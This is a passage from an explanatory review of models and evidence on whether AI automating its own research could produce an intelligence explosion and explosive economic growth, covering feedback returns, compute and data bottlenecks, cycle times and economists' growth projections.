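γ measures how much one more ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Studies from 2023 imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a one-point improvement is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. A company gains more from better AI researchers when it spends a larger share of its research budget on running them. With γ at 0.3 and a return of 1, x would pass the threshold once about half of all research spending went on running AI. With γ at 0.15, x would fall just short even if all research spending went on running AI. The data on γ are old, and no company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running AI.

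### Acceleration in only some skills

Even if the product exceeds 1, acceleration may be limited to the skills that AI research needs. To speed up its own development, AI has to get better at finding improvements to algorithms, which software can often test within hours. The product can exceed 1 without AI getting better at managing a hospital or judging a legal dispute.

Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad. They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and slower progress elsewhere. Narrow ability could still lead to broad ability. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

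Benchmarks can also make narrow progress look unlimited. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between mistakes rises towards infinity, which only means that its accuracy on the tested tasks approaches 100 per cent. He makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system could have an infinite time horizon on METR's computer tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

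### Acceleration that stops

Acceleration may also be brief because AI improves only one part of the training process. If that part uses half of the compute in a training run, improving it can at most double efficiency, by Amdahl's law. Some components also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

In Burtsev's model, acceleration stops when research gets too hard. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research, the number is

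reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

Faster AI research would keep accelerating itself if each improvement in AI led to a larger one in the next cycle of development. Some of the gain from each improvement is lost when AI's ideas fail tests or wait for human review.

In one version of the model, research gets harder at a rate of 2 / (1 − p), where p is the share of an approach's potential that researchers have already used up. If the surviving gain is 5, the ratio of that gain to this rate starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when 60 per cent of the potential is gone. After that, the feedback weakens unless someone finds a new approach.

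Measurements at one company could miss acceleration across the industry. Suppose two companies copy each other's methods, and each improvement at one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company would sustain acceleration alone, but the two together would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

The pace of progress alone does not show whether the reproduction number is above or below 1, because more money and staff also speed up progress, and self-sustaining acceleration can start slowly. Burtsev's numbers are illustrations, and he does not estimate the reproduction number for any real company.

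### How long each cycle takes

If each design in the earlier example takes three quarters as long as the last, the times of 12 months, 9 months and so on never add up to more than 48 months. Taken literally, infinitely many generations of machines would arrive within four years. But the twentieth would have to be finished in about a day and a half, and later ones in seconds.

Ord argues that a minimum cycle time is the main obstacle to an explosion in the mathematical sense, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. With such a minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. It can become infinite only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and if their gains add up without limit.

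Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it multiplies about 310-fold in a year but is still finite on any later date. Many earlier models exclude this possibility because they treat progress as continuous and assume that its speed is proportional to A^r, so any r above 1 leads to infinite capability at some date.

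He expects the minimum time needed to make an improvement to vary widely across AI development. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest feedback loops would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

Ord considers it plausible that progress would go through four phases:

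1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI shortens the cycles, so the percentage growth rate rises.
3. The cycles can't get any shorter, and progress is exponential again at a much faster rate.
4. Capability approaches a limit and progress slows down.

The condition from Cunningham and colleagues could hold in the second phase and fail in the third, so a product above 1 today would be evidence for an explosion but could not confirm one. Ord's minimum times are judgements rather than measurements, and he suggests requiring companies to report how long their cycles take. He also stresses that faster research could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, the world would still have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

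### More AI researchers or more able ones

The condition treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption, arguing, for example, that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

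For research to keep accelerating, the range of tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers both have to grow fast enough. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output in the model can reach at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone, even if AI labour costs nothing. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is more than 360 times. But being able to do more tasks does not create more AI workers. If a company's chips can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, then however many tasks AI can do, output can at most double.

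The paper calculates a return for each kind of progress, and acceleration continues in the long run only if both are above 1. Over the periods the data cover, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Using logarithmic growth rates, the efficiency return is

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability return starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, if research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. About 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons came from better software and the rest from more compute. The result is

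(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 describes how task lengths vary, 0.46 is the share due to software, and 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon. 0.39 reflects how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest, and 0.86 is again the growth rate of research staff.

The baseline figures therefore just meet both conditions. In a simulation that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. The ranges only reflect disagreement in the published data, so this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Acceleration continued in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of values and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

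These results are consistent with a product of 0.56 today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been so far, while this model calculates whether it would eventually be strong enough to keep research accelerating as AI takes over more tasks. The model may be too optimistic because it leaves out the compute that experiments need, or too pessimistic because it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

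### The case that an explosion is possible

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that better software alone could cause an explosion. They assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research, and they put the return to research between 1 and 4. Chan and colleagues made a similar case in September 2026. That paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, as well as Eth and Davidson, so the two papers are not independent.

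Under full automation, better software either lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips or makes each one more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that in both cases effective research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This makes x × c equal to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1.

They take their returns from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1.

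The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.31 (2^0.39), so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. If λ is 1 and the return stays the same, reaching ten times today's pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. An explosion could therefore be much slower even if the estimated return is right. The starting point is more conservative, because the calculation begins at today's pace even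 though full automation would itself add a huge number of AI researchers.

The weakest premise is that the return would stay above 1 if compute stopped growing. The estimates come from years in which AI companies rapidly increased their compute, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the added compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates too high. They also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which biases those estimates downward.

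They conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Forecasters were more doubtful. In August 2025, METR asked them how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

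### The case against

The main argument against an explosion is that better algorithms may be useless without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If A is 5 and T is 10, doubling A doubles capability from 50 to 100. Doubling A again changes nothing until the company gets more compute. Capability would stay at 100 even if AI made research on algorithms a thousand times as fast.

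The formula is a deliberate exaggeration of Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most past efficiency gains depended on scale. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow progress.

Data may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Companies seem able to gain from better filtering of internet text only once. They can more easily add practice problems that software can check, which makes a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one.

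The case against an explosion is weakest where it treats past research as a guide to research with fixed compute. If companies could no longer add chips, they might look for methods that don't need more of them. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and the case for an explosion also depends on that number.

Politics could also interfere. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would slow AI progress if it depends on growing compute. But self-sustaining acceleration by definition needs no additional compute, so blocking new data centres would not be enough to stop it. Governments would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already have.

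## From faster research to economic growth

Even if AI research keeps accelerating itself, the economy might speed up very little for years. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electric power, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and many such inventions also made research more productive, but none changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. The post is by the managing editor of a journal that published Charles Jones's latest article on AI.

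### How success shrinks a sector

A new idea raises growth only after a firm has turned it into something useful, others have adopted it and customers have bought it. Even then, the effect depends on the industry's size, because the economy's growth is roughly the average of its industries' growth, weighted by their shares of spending. If AI raised productivity growth from 3 to 6 per cent a year in an industry that accounts for 2 per cent of output, the whole economy would grow only 0.06 percentage points faster.

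The weights also change over time, a problem that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When an industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper. If people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, spending shifts towards work that improves slowly, such as nursing or repairs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose an industry that takes 20 per cent of spending grows by 10 per cent a year, and everything else grows by 1 per cent. The economy then grows by 2.8 per cent. Once the industry's share has fallen to 5 per cent, the economy grows by less than 1.5 per cent.

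Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Yet the number of transistors on a chip grew 50-million-fold over five decades.

Aghion and his co-authors treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, growth could become explosive, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself would keep rising.

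### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each of several industries, limited to tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. They then asked it how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business as a whole, the machines' share of tasks rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did.

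The next step was to work out how fast the machines themselves had improved:

1. When machines take over a task, the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this alone raised the productivity of labour by about 2.4 per cent a year.
2. The productivity of labour actually rose by 2.3 per cent a year. People's improvement at any given task, together with all other sources of growth, therefore came to roughly −0.1 per cent.
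3. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so better machines must have supplied about 1.3 points. Because machines accounted for only 35 per cent of costs, they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people did (the division uses unrounded figures).

The gap ranged from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computer manufacturing across the industries studied. It is plausible that people improved so little. Jones and Tonetti point out that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

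Automation mattered because it moved tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown at least 87 per cent less.

The weakest part of the paper is its history of automation, which ChatGPT generated. If tasks were automated at half the rate in that history, the estimated minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is also marked preliminary, and its estimates have already changed. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points, though it defined the gap slightly differently.

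### What unlimited software would add

Bottlenecks limit the whole economy in the same way as they limit a single research field. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set it at 0.3, which means tighter bottlenecks than the 0.5 implied by Benjamin Jones's preferred value for research. The table shows the gains in output for three values of σ:

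| σ | Unlimited software (2% of output) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but people who used to do cognitive work could take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, the gain would rise from 19 per cent to 78 per cent (1.19 × 1.5 ≈ 1.78). Few accountants could retrain as electricians that easily, so the gain would probably lie between these two figures.

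### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between research and economic output. Part of what the economy produces pays for research that improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research.

Higher productivity also raises output indirectly, because firms invest part of the extra output in more machines. If firms invest a constant share of output, a 1 per cent rise in productivity eventually raises output by 1/(1 − capital's share of income) per cent. At the present share of 42 per cent, that is 1.7 per cent. If capital's share rose to 90 per cent, it would be 10 per cent, and at 100 per cent output would keep rising indefinitely. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating all production would change growth dramatically even without automated research, because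 machines could then build more machines without people.

Jones and Tonetti ran their model twice. In one run, machines keep improving at the average pace of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing.

| | Past pace continues | Computer industry's pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Income per person in 2040, relative to the old trend | 1.03 times | about 2.4 times |
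| Income per person in 2060, relative to the old trend | 1.13 times | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026) gives slightly higher figures from a newer run. If the past pace continues, income is 4 per cent above trend in 2040 and 15 per cent above in 2060. In the fast case, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040.

The dates in the fast case are better read as years after machines begin to improve at the rate this case assumes, because the simulated economy starts out growing at twice the historical rate. In the slow case, the paths look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never manage the last 3 per cent.

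Other economists also disagree about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Over ten years, productivity would gain at most 1 per cent on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent on Aghion and Bunel's.

### Research fields that speed one another up

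*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields instead of a single stock of ideas. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up others. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is enough alone.

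A simple case with one field and no economic loop shows how automation works against diminishing returns. Let a be the share of research that AI does, and n the growth rate of the human research workforce. If AI's research labour grows in step with technology, and people and AI combine without strict bottlenecks, the idea production function gives

long-run growth = λ × (1 − a) × n / (β − λ × a)

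Growth accelerates without limit once λ × a reaches β, where a is the share of research that AI does. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and n at 1 per cent, technology grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, by 4 per cent if AI does a third of the research, and by 11 per cent if it does 45 per cent. If AI does half the research, λ × a equals β and there is no steady growth rate.

In this example, doubling long-run growth requires two thirds of the research automation that would cause an explosion. The fraction is always more than half, because growth in the human workforce contributes less as AI does more of the research.

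In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields. The model is simple, and the six years have not started, because AI does not yet do all software research. The more useful finding is that the model requires so little automation outside software.

### Where the two models differ

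The most important difference is how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. If they take over 1.7 per cent of those tasks a year, the number left halves in about 41 years. At the 4 per cent measured for computers, it halves in about 17. As in a single research field, halving the human tasks can double output even under fixed proportions, if machines are plentiful and the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. If the human tasks halved every year instead of every 41 years, output per worker could double every year despite the bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues likewise conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

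If automation is slow, the result depends heavily on how strongly the unautomated tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how firms substitute machines for workers, and those findings may not apply to a world where machines do nearly everything.

The models also differ on whether advances in AI research can speed up chip design. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine, so AI research cannot advance first and then speed up chip design. In the network model, AI research can do this, and better chips would ease the shortage of computing power that might otherwise stop progress in software. How much this helps depends on how strongly an advance in one field speeds up the other.

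*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor, attributes nearly the whole dispute to different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that the rapid rise in METR's time horizons will carry over to physical tasks. That is a large inference, since METR's tasks are all done on computers. Charles Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a US defence agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He doubts that machines will soon be able to calm a confused patient with dementia or rewire an old building. This disagreement is about something people can observe within a few years.

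### What economists and AI optimists assume

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that little in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI. The model extrapolates from decades of automation, but optimists think the past three to five years show that those decades are a poor guide. The model is therefore unlikely to change their minds.

He suggests five changes:

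- Firms could direct research at the tasks that hold output back, instead of improving all machines together.
- AI ideas could be separate from other ideas, so that AI can speed up its own development.
- AI could change the idea production function itself, for example by helping scientists recombine earlier work (a higher φ) or avoid duplicated effort (a higher λ).
- "Digital workers" could form a third kind of input, which companies can add much faster than the human population grows.
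- People and machines could share a task, so that better machines also make workers more productive at the tasks that remain bottlenecks.

The case for directed research is strong because scarce tasks earn high returns, which gives firms an incentive to automate them. But firms had the same incentive in the past, so the historical data already include its effect. Growth would exceed the projection only if AI made it much easier to act on that incentive. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model, and has not modeled them, so the size of their effect is unknown.

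### Limits on the use of ideas

Both models assume that the economy uses the ideas it produces. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the US policy group EIG, questions this assumption. It draws on Fort and colleagues' finding that growth has slowed even though firms still turn research into patents and patents into growth.

EIG suggests two possible causes besides a slower spread of ideas between firms. One is that slower growth of the labour force has reduced the number of new firms. The other is that large companies may use political influence to keep out competitors, and the article cites research in which market leaders had more political connections but were less likely to innovate. Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations.

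Slow adoption alone could keep economic growth from rising when research speeds up. If a new method raises a firm's productivity by 10 per cent and 5 per cent of firms adopt it each year, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth for 20 years. If researchers then invent twice as many methods but managers can still introduce only one at a time, growth rises only to the extent that firms can pick better methods.

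AI might ease this limit too, since a company could use AI to adapt a competitor's published method to its own factory. It would help less with limits that come from customers, regulators or a shortage of new firms.

Economic output also doesn't measure all the benefits of research. Conversable Economist notes that better health could matter more to people than faster growth. A treatment that gives retired people ten more healthy years might add almost nothing to income per person, and could even lower it because more people would share the same output.
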